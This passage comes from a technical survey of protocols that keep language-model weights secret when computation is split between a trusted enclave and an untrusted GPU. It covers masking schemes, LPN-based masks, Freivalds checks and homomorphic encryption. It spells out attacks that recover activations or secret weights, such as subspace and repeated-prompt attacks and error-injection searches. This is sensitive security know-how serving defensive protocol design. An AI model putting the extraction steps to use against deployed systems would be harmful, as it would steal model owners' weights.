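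SLIP's security proof requires fresh, uniform masks, so whether it covers the estimate depends on how the trusted party gets the 50 vectors. If the trusted party draws 50 new uniform vectors every time and adds them, the sum is uniform and the proof applies. But a single new vector would be just as secure, so there would be no reason to use 50. If the trusted party reuses a fixed set of 50, the proof does not apply.

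Combinations of 50 fixed vectors don't qualify as pseudorandom masks either, because an attacker can easily tell them from truly random ones. The attacker can submit the same prompt 52 times, take one token's message at a split layer from each run, and subtract the first copy from the others. The 51 differences are always linearly dependent if the masks are stored combinations, but almost never if the masks are fresh.

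With prompts of 32 tokens, the guarantee at each layer would fail at the 19th token of the second prompt. By repeating prompts, the attacker could then learn all but 50 of the 4,096 independent linear functions of each activation vector. Because the activations are small compared with the prime, the attacker could probably find the remaining 50 by lattice reduction, a standard technique for finding small solutions to equations modulo a prime. The attacker would then know the activations and could use them in the same linear equations that broke the naive split.

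### Getting fresh masks from elsewhere

Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send the enclave batches of single-use masks and cancellation terms. In a system like TransLinkGuard running LLaMA-3 8B, every token needs 32 cancellation terms of 4,096 numbers each, or about 0.5 MB. A connection of 25 MB per second, the speed in SLIP's estimate, could deliver enough terms for about 48 tokens per second, which is more than the protected system can generate. But the device would depend on the network, which defeats one purpose of running the model locally.

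The server would also have to do 1.9 billion multiplications per token, roughly a quarter of what the whole model needs. The fraction is low because TransLinkGuard masks only one matrix product in each block. If a protocol masked every product that involves a weight matrix, the server would do about as many multiplications as it would need to compute those products for the user, although it could do them in advance and in large batches.

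Saini and colleagues consider it an open problem to use fresh randomness for every query without doing a full multiplication each time. Carnival, a protocol by Bruhns and colleagues, addresses this by moving most of the preparation to the untrusted GPU, but its security depends on a hardness assumption.

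## Cheaper masks under a hardness assumption

Combining a small fixed pool of stored masks takes little computation but is insecure. A better method might stretch a short secret into a long mask that no efficient attacker can tell from a uniform one. Because the secret is shorter than the mask, security would be only computational and would depend on some problem being hard. Below, $A$ is the matrix that the untrusted machine multiplies by.

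### Carnival's secret subsets

In Carnival, Bruhns and colleagues move the multiplications to the GPU:

1. Once, during set-up, the GPU draws $n$ public random vectors $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and computes the products $u_i = A s_i$.
2. For each mask, the enclave draws $n$ secret bits $k_i$ and adds up the vectors whose bit is 1, which gives $r = \sum_i k_i s_i$.
3. The enclave adds up the matching products. Because multiplication is linear, $\sum_i k_i u_i = A r$, the cancellation term.

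In the earlier masking example, the exposed row is $(2, 2)$ and the activations are $(4, 6)$, modulo 101. If the public vectors are $(90, 50)$, $(17, 33)$ and $(60, 8)$, their products with the row are 78, 100 and 35. With secret bits 1, 0 and 1, the mask is the sum of the first and third vectors, $(49, 58)$, and the cancellation term is $78 + 35 \equiv 12$. The enclave sends $(53, 64)$, the GPU returns 32, and the enclave subtracts 12 to get the correct result, 20.

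Finding the bits from the sum is the subset-sum problem. Bruhns and colleagues assume it is one-way, meaning the sum is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They then use Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor's 1996 proof that if subset sums of $n$ numbers modulo $p$ are one-way, and $p$ is somewhat more than $n$ bits long, the sums are also pseudorandom. The best attack that Bruhns and colleagues know of takes about $2^{0.283n}$ steps, so they choose $n = 453$ to make it take $2^{128}$ steps.

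For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the enclave would add about half of the 453 vectors and their products. Each mask would take 1.9 million additions, whereas computing a fresh cancellation term would take 16.8 million multiplications.

Bruhns and colleagues report a speedup of 2.2 to 11, but they didn't measure Carnival itself. They timed ordinary matrix multiplication on an H100 GPU and in an SGX enclave, found the GPU 1,000 to 5,000 times as fast, and divided by 453. This compares one product in the enclave with 453 on the GPU. It leaves out the enclave's additions and the method's main advantage, which is that one set-up serves many masks.

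### Why Carnival's masks leak

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) shows that Carnival, contrary to its security claim, can leak linear information about the client's input. The claim relies on a theorem that doesn't fit the protocol. The theorem concerns sums of single numbers modulo a prime of more than 453 bits, but Slalom's prime has 24 bits, and Carnival uses the same 453 secret bits to select vectors with thousands of entries.

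Every mask therefore lies in the space spanned by the 453 public vectors. If there are 4,096 activations, the attacker can find 3,643 independent linear combinations in which the mask always cancels. A fixed pool of stored masks has the same weakness, but here the attacker knows the vectors from the start.

Repeated queries expose the rest. If the same activations arrive twice, subtracting one message from the other leaves

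$$\sum_i (k_i - k_i')\,s_i,$$

which gives the attacker 4,096 linear equations in 453 unknowns. Wherever the solution is 1, the first bit was 1 and the second was 0, and wherever it is $-1$, the reverse. Two messages reveal about half of each key. After 20 repetitions, the chance that any bit remains hidden is less than one in a thousand, and the attacker can then remove the masks completely. Slalom's attacker would have to wait for a client to repeat an input, but someone who has stolen a device running SLIP could simply enter the same prompt 20 times.

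Using more public vectors doesn't help. Spanning the whole space requires at least 4,096, and adding up half of those, along with their products, takes 16.8 million additions, so the enclave might as well compute the cancellation term directly.

### Sparse noise and the subspace attack

Braverman and Newman avoid the subspace attack by adding a second ingredient to the mask. A public random matrix $L$ has as many rows as there are activations but far fewer columns. For each mask, the trusted party draws a short uniform vector $r$ and a sparse vector $s$, in which each entry is zero with probability $1-\mu$ and otherwise uniformly random. The mask and its cancellation term are

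$$Lr + s \qquad\text{and}\qquad A(Lr+s) = (AL)\,r + As.$$

The product $AL$ is the same for every mask, so the untrusted machine can compute it once if it has $A$. Computing $As$ takes little work because it uses only the columns of $A$ that correspond to nonzero entries of $s$.

The assumption, called learning parity with noise (LPN), is that nobody can efficiently distinguish $Lr+s$ from a uniform vector, even knowing $L$. LPN resembles learning with errors, but has large errors in a few places instead of small errors everywhere.

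In the earlier example with the single stored mask $(1, 2, 3)$, the attacker could use the message $(24, 46, 65)$ to compute the correct value of $2a_1 - a_2$, which was 2. Adding the sparse vector $s = (0, 7, 0)$ changes the message to $(24, 53, 65)$, and the same calculation gives $-5$. The attacker still gets the correct value of $3a_1 - a_3$, which is 7, because $s$ is zero in the first and third entries, but can't tell which of the two results is correct.

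In a realistic layer, almost every answer is wrong. If $L$ has 1,024 columns, a typical combination that cancels all of them uses 1,025 entries of the message. At a noise rate of 0.09, about 92 of these entries are noisy, and a single noisy entry makes the result uniformly random.

### Counting operations at a realistic size

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with these parameters, the trusted party's work for one mask is as follows:

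- $Lr$ takes $4{,}096 \times 1{,}024 \approx 4.2$ million multiplications.
- $(AL)r$ takes another 4.2 million.
- $As$ takes about 1.5 million, since $s$ has about 369 nonzero entries.

The total is 9.9 million, or 59% of the 16.8 million in the full product. This is a saving, but once the secret part is included, SLIP's trusted party would still do about 61% of the layer's work, compared with the 10% limit that Jain and colleagues suggest.

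Braverman and Newman give no concrete parameters, so the security of this choice needs checking. An attacker can guess the activations, subtract them from the message and test whether the remainder is a mask of this form. In the basic attack, the attacker picks 1,024 entries, assumes they contain no noise, solves for $r$ by Gaussian elimination and checks the solution against the other entries. The assumption holds with probability $0.91^{1024}$, about $2^{-139}$, so this attack is infeasible.

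The attacker could also search for combinations that cancel $L$ while using unusually few entries. By a counting argument, a random $L$ of this size over a 31-bit field almost certainly has no such combination with fewer than about 920 entries. Even the best test of this kind would have an advantage of only about $2^{-125}$. These parameters therefore withstand linear tests, but another kind of algorithm might still succeed.

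They also require more computation than some alternatives. Using 400 columns and a noise rate of 0.21 reduces the work to 6.8 million multiplications, and the basic attack then succeeds with probability $2^{-136}$.

### Recursion and the asymptotic cost

The dense products with $r$ account for most of the work. Braverman and Newman reduce it by making $r$ itself an LPN vector, $r = L_2 r_2 + s_2$, where $r_2$ is shorter still. The mask becomes

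$$L_1L_2\,r_2 + L_1 s_2 + s_1,$$

and the untrusted machine computes $L_1L_2$, $AL_1$ and $AL_1L_2$ in advance. In the example with 1,024 columns, a second level with 256 columns and a noise rate of 0.31 would lower the cost from 9.9 to 6.2 million multiplications. The proof replaces one level at a time with uniform randomness, so the attacker's total advantage is at most the sum of the advantages at each level.

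With enough levels, the trusted party's work per product grows as

$$O\bigl((m+n)\,n^{\epsilon}\bigr)$$

for an $m$ by $n$ matrix and some $\epsilon < 1$, compared with $mn$ for computing the product itself. The exponent comes from the assumption that LPN remains hard when the noise rate falls as $n^{\epsilon-1}$. Each product still takes one round trip, and the untrusted machine's work rises only slightly.

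We can learn little from this formula about layers of the size used today. If $\epsilon = 1/2$, a vector with 4,096 entries would have a noise rate of $1/64$. With 1,024 columns, the basic attack would succeed once in about ten million attempts, which is well within an attacker's reach. Braverman and Newman warn that LPN doesn't weaken gradually as its parameters shrink.

Vaikuntanathan and Zamir independently found a very similar recursive construction, and use it in *Improving Algorithmic Efficiency Using Cryptography* to speed up algorithms that multiply by random matrices. According to Braverman and Newman, their construction would slightly reduce the server's work in secure delegation but increase the client's.

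### A sparse vector and a wide matrix

The dual version of LPN removes the dense vector. The mask is $Ps$, where $P$ is a public random matrix and $s$ is sparse, and the cancellation term is $(AP)s$. To compute this term, the trusted party combines only a few columns of the precomputed matrix $AP$, which takes on the order of $\mu mn$ multiplications.

Braverman and Newman describe $P$ as square in this version, which would be insecure. A random square matrix over a large field is almost always invertible, so the attacker could multiply the message by $P^{-1}$:

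$$P^{-1}(a + Ps) = P^{-1}a + s.$$

The matrix $P$ must have more columns than rows, as in the general definition of the dual problem, so that it has no inverse. If $P$ had an inverse, an attacker could use it to undo the multiplication. With a noise rate of 0.09, about 91% of the resulting entries would be exact linear functions of the activations $a$. An attacker who guessed the activations correctly could then subtract $P^{-1}a$ to reveal the sparse vector.

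Merbaum and colleagues use a matrix $P$ with eight times as many columns as rows. For 4,096 activations, $s$ has 32,768 entries, exactly 157 of them nonzero. The cancellation term takes $157 \times 4{,}096 \approx 643{,}000$ multiplications, or 3.8% of the full product. They choose $P$ from a family of error-correcting codes called RAA codes, so the work of generating the mask grows only in proportion to the length of $s$.

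RAA codes are designed so that every linear test of the mask depends on at least half of the positions in $s$. The chance that all 157 nonzero entries of $s$ fall outside those positions is at most $2^{-157}$. But RAA codes have much more structure than a random matrix, and Merbaum and colleagues call them only plausibly suitable for dual LPN. Braverman, Jain and Newman (2026), in *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*, caution that extra structure has often led to attacks in code-based cryptography.

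| Method for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | Trusted party's operations per mask | Share of the full product | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh uniform mask | 16.8 million | 100% | No saving |
| Carnival with 453 vectors | 1.9 million additions | 11% | Masks lie in a known subspace |
| LPN, 1,024 columns | 9.9 million | 59% | Modest saving |
| LPN with a second level | 6.2 million | 37% | Modest saving |
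| Dual LPN with an RAA code | 0.64 million, plus generating the mask | about 4% | Large storage, structured code |

With the dual version, SLIP's trusted party could mask a layer and multiply by 50 secret components using about 6% of the layer's multiplications. Generating fresh masks would add to this, but the total would stay within the 10% limit. SLIP's message proof would still hold, but with computational rather than information-theoretic security. Merbaum and colleagues note that an attacker's advantage over $q$ messages is at most $q$ times the advantage for one.

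Storage is the main obstacle. The matrix $AP$ has 134 million entries, eight times as many as $A$, and takes 537 MB at four bytes per entry. For the 224 matrices in SLIP's simplified Llama 2, this comes to 120 GB. The trusted party can't keep this data on the untrusted machine and fetch only the columns it needs, because fetching them would reveal where $s$ is nonzero. Each mask would then lie in a known space of only 157 dimensions. Encrypting the columns wouldn't hide which ones the trusted party reads.

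### Measurements on matrices and language models

Merbaum and colleagues measured how long it takes to make and remove masks on a single processor thread. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it took 0.65 milliseconds, compared with 8.24 for the product itself. For a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix, it took 3.3 milliseconds, compared with 135. Below a width of about 1,000, the trusted party saves little or no time. The set-up for the 4,096-wide matrix takes a few seconds, so the trusted party saves time overall only after several hundred products, unless another machine does the set-up.

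Their system, Maverick, also runs complete language models, with the client computing attention and the other nonlinear steps. With one trusted and one untrusted H200 GPU in the same machine, Qwen2.5-72B generated 18 to 22 tokens per second, excluding the time the client spent preparing masks beforehand. The masked protocol can therefore run at a useful speed, but these figures don't measure how long it could do so before running out of masks. MOSAIC, which also hides the weights, generated about 1.8 tokens per second in the same comparison, but its time included making the masks.

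Maverick rounds weights to 8-bit integers and chooses the scale of each input vector so that no sum can wrap around a 31-bit prime. The rounding raised Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.6744 to 3.6748. This loss is much smaller than the accuracy losses reported for some earlier masking systems, which suggests that computing in a finite field doesn't have to make a large language model less accurate.

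The weights in these experiments are public and only the input is secret. There seem to be no measurements of LPN masks in a protocol like SLIP, where the trusted party also has secret weights, or of Carnival on any neural network. Other designs need far less storage than Maverick. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports that a client can use Llama 2-70B with 179 MB of local storage, but Merbaum and colleagues say this protocol requires two servers that don't collude.

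### Matrices with a secret shortcut

LPN can also supply the random-looking matrix $A'$ with which Braverman and Newman hide a private matrix $A$. They call such a matrix trapdoored, and they use the same word for masks like $Lr + s$, which their owner can quickly produce together with their products with $A$. Their full protocol uses both. The client sends $A + A'$ once and $v + v'$ for each query, then computes

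$$(A+A')(v+v') - A'(v+v') - Av' = Av.$$

In SLIP's terms, $A + A'$ is the exposed part and $-A'$ is the secret part. If LPN is hard, this partition is safe for the same reason as one with a uniformly random exposed part, but here the secret part has a short description.

The LPN version sets $A' = HL^T + S$, with a secret random matrix $H$ and a secret sparse matrix $S$. The untrusted machine can compute $L^T(v+v')$, which leaves the client about 5.7 million multiplications for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with the parameters above. The vector's mask adds another 9.9 million, and the total of 15.6 million eliminates almost all of the saving. The method would be worthwhile only with larger matrices or better parameters.

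Braverman and colleagues study a candidate that doesn't rely on LPN. The owner starts with a matrix such as the identity and repeatedly adds a random multiple of one random row to another. To multiply a vector by the result, the owner replays the same steps on the vector's entries, with one multiplication and one addition per step. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that on the order of $n \log^2 n$ steps make the matrix look random. For $n = 4{,}096$, that would be about 280,000 steps if the unknown constant factor were 1.

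As evidence, they prove that any fixed set of $k$ entries becomes nearly uniform after on the order of $k + n\log n$ steps, for a fixed small error. This rules out tests that look at only a few entries chosen in advance, but making the whole matrix nearly uniform takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, which would remove the saving. The theorem also requires a field so large that, for $n = 4{,}096$, a single element would take up about 300 MB, whereas Maverick's field elements fit in four bytes. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to fields of every size.

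## Untrusted machines that return wrong answers

Regardless of how the trusted party makes its masks, the secrecy proofs so far assume that the untrusted machine multiplies correctly. Wrong answers can corrupt the output and reveal the secret weights, even though every masked message still looks random.

### How an error reveals a hidden value

In the masking example, modulo 101, the undivided row is $(7, 3)$, the activations are $(4, 6)$ and the result is 46. The untrusted party should return 98. The trusted party then subtracts the cancellation term and adds its own secret part to get 46. If the untrusted party returns $98 - \delta$ instead, subtracting the cancellation term removes the mask but not the error, so the trusted party applies ReLU to $46 - \delta$.

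The attacker submits the same prompt several times with different errors $\delta$ and watches the model's final output. When $\delta$ is below 46, changing it changes the neuron's activation and generally the output. From 46 to 50, ReLU returns 0 and the output stays the same. By repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 50, the attacker needs about six queries to find where the output stops changing, which reveals that the hidden result is 46.

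An attacker who knows a hidden result can also replace it with any other value by choosing the right error. This gives the attacker control over the inputs of the next layer:

1. The attacker finds the results of the previous layer for one prompt, then picks errors that change its activations from $(4, 6)$ to $(1, 0)$.
2. The row's result is now $7\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 0 = 7$, which the attacker finds with the same search.
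3. With the activations $(0, 1)$, the result is 3.
4. Subtracting the exposed row $(2, 2)$ from $(7, 3)$ gives the secret row $(5, 1)$.

Smooth activation functions don't prevent this. SiLU, for example, has a single minimum, at an input of about $-1.28$. When the error moves a neuron's value through that point, all the output scores briefly stop changing, which again reveals the value.

The simulator for an honest-but-curious attacker can't reproduce this record. The simulator receives $\Theta(x)$, the output of the correct model, but the real record contains the output of a model with an altered hidden layer. In general, nobody can compute that output from $x$, $\Theta(x)$ and the exposed weights, so the attacker has learned more than the protocol permits.

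### The same attack in two-party inference

Researchers in two-party computation had already met this problem. In many of their protocols, the server holds a mask $r$ for each hidden value $y$, and the client holds $y - r$. The client can add an error to its share without the server noticing. According to *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), the MUSE paper (Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) showed that a malicious client can use such errors to reconstruct all the model's weights.

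Chen and Fan (2022), in *SEEK*, state that the MUSE attack needs $1/n_c$ queries per weight. Here $n_c$ is presumably the number of classes, since each query returns one score per class and therefore gives $n_c$ equations. A ten-class network with a million weights would then take about 100,000 queries. They give a figure of about 200 queries per weight for the black-box attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, although the largest network in that work took only about 30 per weight.

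The MUSE attack needs the scores, but Chen and Fan's own attack needs only the winning label. It starts from an input on the boundary between two labels. The client subtracts a number from a neuron's value before ReLU and adds the same number afterwards. If the neuron is on, the two changes cancel until the subtraction is large enough to switch it off, which moves the input off the boundary. For a neuron that is off, the client looks for the smallest addition that switches it on. The test works at any depth because it disturbs only one neuron at a time.

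On the image classifier ResNet-18, this took fewer than 50 queries per weight, with an average error below 0.03%. The network has about 11 million weights, so copying all of them could take half a billion queries. A limit on queries would help the owner much more here than against the MUSE attack.

MUSE's defence attaches a secret tag to each hidden value. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes the usual form of such tags, in which the parties hold shares of both a value $x$ and its tag $\Delta x$, and no single party knows the key $\Delta$. To avoid detection, a client who adds $\delta$ to $x$ would also have to add $\Delta\delta$ to the tag, but can only guess that number. In MUSE, Lehmkuhl and colleagues still assume an honest-but-curious server.

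The tags made MUSE at least 15 times as expensive as DELPHI, a similar system for honest clients. Later systems reduced the cost:

- Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, in *SIMC*, cut communication for activation functions by a factor of 28 to 33 and made the whole protocol at least four times as efficient as MUSE.
- Xu and colleagues then made it 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast as SIMC.
- Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026), in *CRISP*, report up to 94% less communication and up to 43% less delay than SIMC.

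Fang and colleagues also found a possible leak in SIMC, which computes ReLU with garbled circuits. These circuits let two parties evaluate a function on encrypted bits. The leak occurs only if an implementation reuses a circuit for several inputs to save time. The client can then link the encrypted bits to their real values. This gives it the inputs and outputs of each layer, so it can solve for the weights, as in the naive split. The tags don't prevent this because the client doesn't have to cheat.

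Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) note that most two-party and multi-party protocols for transformers still assume honest participants, because protecting against malicious ones adds substantial overhead.

### Checking a product without repeating it

SLIP's trusted party doesn't need tags, because it has the exposed matrix and the message it sent. It could check each answer by repeating the multiplication, but then outsourcing would save it no computation. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check in 1977 that takes much less computation.

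Suppose the exposed matrix has the rows $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$, still modulo 101, and the masked message is $(94, 56)$. The correct answer is $(98, 60)$. The check works as follows:

1. Before the query, the trusted party draws a secret random vector $z = (5, 9)$ and computes $v = zW^D = 5\cdot(2,2) + 9\cdot(1,3) = (19, 37)$.
2. When the answer arrives, it computes $z\cdot(98, 60) = 1{,}030 \equiv 20$.
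3. It also computes $v\cdot(94, 56) = 3{,}858 \equiv 20$. The numbers match, so it accepts the answer.

If the untrusted party returns $(99, 60)$, step 2 gives 25 instead of 20, and the trusted party aborts.

An answer with error $e$ passes only if $z\cdot e = 0$. If $e$ is nonzero, at least one of its entries is nonzero, say the first. Whatever values the trusted party draws for the other entries of $z$, exactly one value of $z$'s first entry makes $z\cdot e$ zero, so the error passes with probability $1/p$. In the example, the error $(1, 78)$ would pass, since $5 + 9\cdot 78 = 707 = 7\cdot 101$, but the attacker can't know this without knowing $z$.

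Jain and colleagues use $k$ independent check vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $Z$. The trusted party computes the verification matrix $V = ZW^D$ in advance. At every layer, it checks whether $Z$ times the answer equals $V$ times the message. An error passes all $k$ checks with probability $1/p^k$. The first layer also needs a check, although its input needs no mask.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and two check vectors, the checks take 16,384 multiplications, or 0.1% of the full product. Computing $V$ takes as much work as two full products. This adds little work per query if the trusted party can reuse $V$ for many queries, but it would triple the preparation work for uniform masks if every query needed a new $V$. Jain and colleagues don't say whether they intend to reuse $V$.

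Tramèr and Boneh reuse check vectors, and checking took little computation in their measurements. With stored check vectors, an enclave that checked the GPU's answers without masking them ran VGG16 up to 20.3 times as fast as an enclave that ran the whole network. It stored 36 MB instead of 550 MB, because the check vectors replaced the weights.

Every answer is checked, so an attacker can't cheat selectively, as it can with SOTER by recognising the challenges and cheating on the other answers. Field arithmetic is exact, so a correct answer always passes. Checks on floating-point products need a tolerance. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), the enclave accepts errors up to a limit calibrated on honest GPU runs. This tolerance may be fine for correctness, since small errors rarely change the text. It would be riskier for a protocol with secret weights,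 because an attacker could add small errors on purpose and measure how the output changes.

### The probability of accepting a wrong answer

Jain and colleagues' Theorem 4 bounds the probability of a wrong result by

$$t = \frac{L}{p^k}$$

for a network with $L$ layers. With $p = 2^{31}-1$ and the 224 matrices of SLIP's simplified Llama 2, this is about $10^{-7}$ for one check vector and $5\times 10^{-17}$ for two. The factor $L$ comes from a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of an undetected error at each layer.

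The factor is unnecessary. The protocol accepts a wrong result only if every wrong answer passes, including the first. Correct answers always pass, so the attacker has learned nothing about the check vectors before sending the first wrong answer. That answer therefore passes with probability $1/p^k$, however many layers follow, which is about $5\times 10^{-10}$ for one check vector and $2\times 10^{-19}$ for two.

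But the theorem is false as stated, because of the definition it uses. Definition 7, called $t$-integrity, requires

$$\Pr[\,\Pi(x) \ne \Theta(x) \mid \Pi(x) \ne \perp\,] \le t,$$

where $\perp$ means that the trusted party aborts. This is the probability that the result is wrong, given that the trusted party accepted it. Consider an untrusted party that always adds 1 to the first output score in the last layer. With $p = 101$ and one check vector, the trusted party aborts in 100 out of 101 runs on average. In the remaining run it accepts, and the result is wrong. Every accepted result is wrong, so the conditional probability is 1. A larger prime or more check vectors would make acceptance rarer, but the conditional probability would still be 1.

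The proof bounds a different quantity, the probability that the result is wrong and the trusted party accepts it:

$$\Pr[\,\Pi(x) \ne \Theta(x) \ \text{and}\ \Pi(x) \ne \perp\,] \le t.$$

In the example this is $1/101$. Tramèr and Boneh's formal definition of integrity already has this form, although their proof also starts with the conditional probability. Replacing Definition 7 with the joint version repairs Theorem 4 without changing the protocol.

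The difference matters to a user who keeps retrying after an abort. If the untrusted machine always cheats, the first result the trusted party accepts will be wrong. With two check vectors, reaching that acceptance would take an impractical number of attempts, but a user with one check vector and a small prime should stop after a few aborts.

### What an abort reveals

Theorem 4 also covers secrecy, but Jain and colleagues give only an informal argument for a malicious attacker. They point out that the trusted party still sends vectors that look uniformly random. This is true, because each fresh mask is independent of any errors the attacker has introduced. But the argument doesn't cover the final output, if there is one, or whether the trusted party aborted, both of which are also in the attacker's record.

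The trusted party must therefore finish all the checks before releasing any output, and withhold the output if any check fails. This is easy to get wrong when generating text. Merbaum and colleagues offer an optimistic mode that generates a whole response and then verifies it in one batch. That is reasonable in Maverick, where the weights are public. In SLIP, the trusted party would have to check each token before releasing it, because otherwise the untrusted party would see tokens from an altered model before the trusted party noticed the error.

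Whether the trusted party aborts must also not depend on secret values. Suppose it replaced Freivalds' check with a test for implausible numbers and aborted whenever a row's result exceeded 48. In the example with the result 46, adding an error of 2 would pass and adding 3 would cause an abort, so the attacker would learn the hidden value from the aborts alone. Running this test after Freivalds' check would stop that attack, but aborts would still reveal which prompts produce large hidden values. Choosing a prime large enough that no result can wrap around is safer and makes the test unnecessary.

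Freivalds' check doesn't have this problem. Whether it fails depends only on $Z$ and the error, and the attacker can calculate the error because it knows the exposed weights and the message. A simulator can therefore imitate a malicious run as follows:

1. It sends uniformly random vectors in place of the masked activations.
2. It computes the correct product for each one with the exposed weights and compares it with the attacker's answer.
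3. If an answer is wrong, it aborts and releases no output.
4. If all the answers are correct, it releases $\Theta(x)$.

This record differs from a real one only when a wrong answer passes the check, which happens with probability at most $1/p^k$. SLIP's protocol therefore keeps the secret weights out of its messages, provided it withholds the output and every layer goes through the trusted party. The second condition excludes the 2024 procedure, because Freivalds' check can't verify activations from layers that the untrusted party runs alone.

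### Many attempts by the same attacker

A laptop thief can return a wrong answer, wait for the abort, and try again with a different prompt or error. The proof has to cover all these adaptive queries together, as it does for an honest-but-curious attacker. The simulator above can do this as long as every query gets fresh masks.

The trusted party must discard the masks from an aborted query. If it reused them, the attacker could force an abort by cheating and then compare two messages with the same mask.

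Reusing the check vectors is less dangerous. Each abort tells the attacker that $z\cdot e$ isn't zero for that error, which rules out a few possible vectors. Tramèr and Boneh note that after $n$ uses the probability of accepting an error grows by at most a factor of $n$. With two check vectors and a 31-bit prime, an attacker who cheats a trillion times has at most about a one in 4.6 million chance of ever succeeding. With one check vector, the bound becomes useless after about two billion attempts.

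If the vectors stay the same, a single success lets the attacker shift hidden values at will and carry out the search from the first example, because every multiple of an error that passed will also pass. The trusted party won't notice the success, so it can't wait for one before replacing the vectors. It must choose $k$ large enough at the start or replace the vectors after a fixed number of aborts.

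Merbaum and colleagues avoid long-lived secrets. They draw a new check vector for each answer but make it sparse, so that combining it with the weights takes little computation. If only 40 of its 4,096 entries are nonzero, a sparse vector alone misses an error in a single position 99% of the time, so they use an error-correcting code to spread any error over many positions. The encoded weight matrix can be public and needs computing only once, but it takes more memory than the original.

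### How this compares with proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs solve a related problem, letting a provider convince customers that an answer came from a particular model without showing them the weights. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, and attaches a proof to each answer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that these proofs take a lot of computation because the prover has to redo the whole inference in a finite field, commit to its intermediate values, and show that each nonlinear step matches a table of permitted inputs and outputs.

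Proving time depends heavily on the system. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose compiler that took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. More specialised provers are much faster. The figures below for FlashProve come from Merbaum and colleagues, and the rest come from Xia and colleagues.

| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 s per token | One A100 GPU |
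| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34 to 0.47 s per token | Server processor |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | 58.8 s for the next token after a prompt of 1,024 | H100 GPU |

Checking a FlashProve proof takes another 21 seconds. With Merbaum and colleagues' method, a laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from the same Llama 4 model. For SLIP's simplified Llama 2, Freivalds' check with two vectors would take 3.7 million multiplications per token, or about 4 milliseconds at a billion multiplications per second. The check requires no extra work from the untrusted machine.

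Proofs are quickly becoming faster to generate. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for Qwen2.5-32B, or about 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. This is 40 to 64 times less time per parameter than zkLLM takes, partly because of a faster GPU. The proof covers every rounding step of an integer model, so it guarantees exactly the same output as that model. But it isn't zero-knowledge yet, so it isn't guaranteed to hide the weights from whoever checks it.

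The zero-knowledge property adds little to SLIP, because the untrusted party has no secrets to hide from the trusted one. The trusted party also applies the nonlinear functions itself, so only the matrix products need checking. Proofs of inference are worth their overhead when the person checking the answer can't have the weights or take part in the computation.

Faster proofs that check only part of the computation don't suit SLIP either. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof of Llama-2-7B and proposes a method that commits to all the activations in 5.8 milliseconds. The customer then checks the neurons along a path through the network. This can expose a provider who secretly runs a different model, since many activations would be wrong. But an attacker who wants SLIP's secret weights needs to alter only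 one neuron at a time, and a check along one path could easily miss the change.

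## Hiding the whole model: encryption and secure hardware

An owner who exposes no weights doesn't need to find a safe way to split the model. Cryptographic protocols let machines compute on numbers they can't read, and secure hardware can run the whole model in memory that the machine's operator isn't meant to access.

### One layer on shared numbers

In two-party inference, a server holds all the weights and a client holds the input. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) explains that neither party learns the other's secret if both follow the protocol.

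The hidden activations would reveal both secrets, so the parties use additive secret sharing. Each party holds a number called a share, and the two shares add up to the activation modulo a fixed number. Each share on its own is uniformly random, like a value hidden by a one-time mask.

The server can multiply its own shares by the weights directly. For the client's shares it needs homomorphic encryption. In the common schemes, the encryption of a number $m$ under a secret key $s$ is a pair $(c, d)$ with

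$$d = c\cdot s + \Delta m + e \pmod q.$$

Here $c$ is random, $e$ is a small random error and $\Delta$ is a large scaling factor. The key's owner computes $d - c\cdot s$ and rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$, which removes the error. Anyone else would have to solve a learning-with-errors problem. Multiplying the pair by a weight multiplies the hidden number by the same weight, and adding two pairs adds the hidden numbers. These operations also increase the error, and if it gets too large, decryption gives a wrong number.

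The calculation reuses the undivided row $(7, 3)$ and the activations $(4, 6)$ from the masking example, modulo 101. The client holds the shares $(90, 50)$ of the activations, and the server holds $(15, 57)$.

1. The client encrypts $(90, 50)$ and sends it to the server.
2. The server multiplies by its weights, which gives an encryption of $7\cdot 90 + 3\cdot 50 = 780 \equiv 73$. It subtracts a random number, say 30, and returns the encrypted result.
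3. The client decrypts this and gets 43.
4. The server computes $7\cdot 15 + 3\cdot 57 = 276 \equiv 74$ from its own shares and adds 30, which gives 3.
5. The numbers 43 and 3 are shares of 46, the correct result. A separate protocol applies ReLU and gives both parties new shares.

The random number in step 2 hides 73 from the client, but the encryption error in the reply can still reveal information about the weights. The client chose the original errors and can work out the reply's error. If the original errors were 1 and $-2$, the reply's error would be $7\cdot 1 - 3\cdot 2 = 1$, which gives the client a linear equation in the weights. The server must therefore hide this error by adding a much larger random error before it replies.

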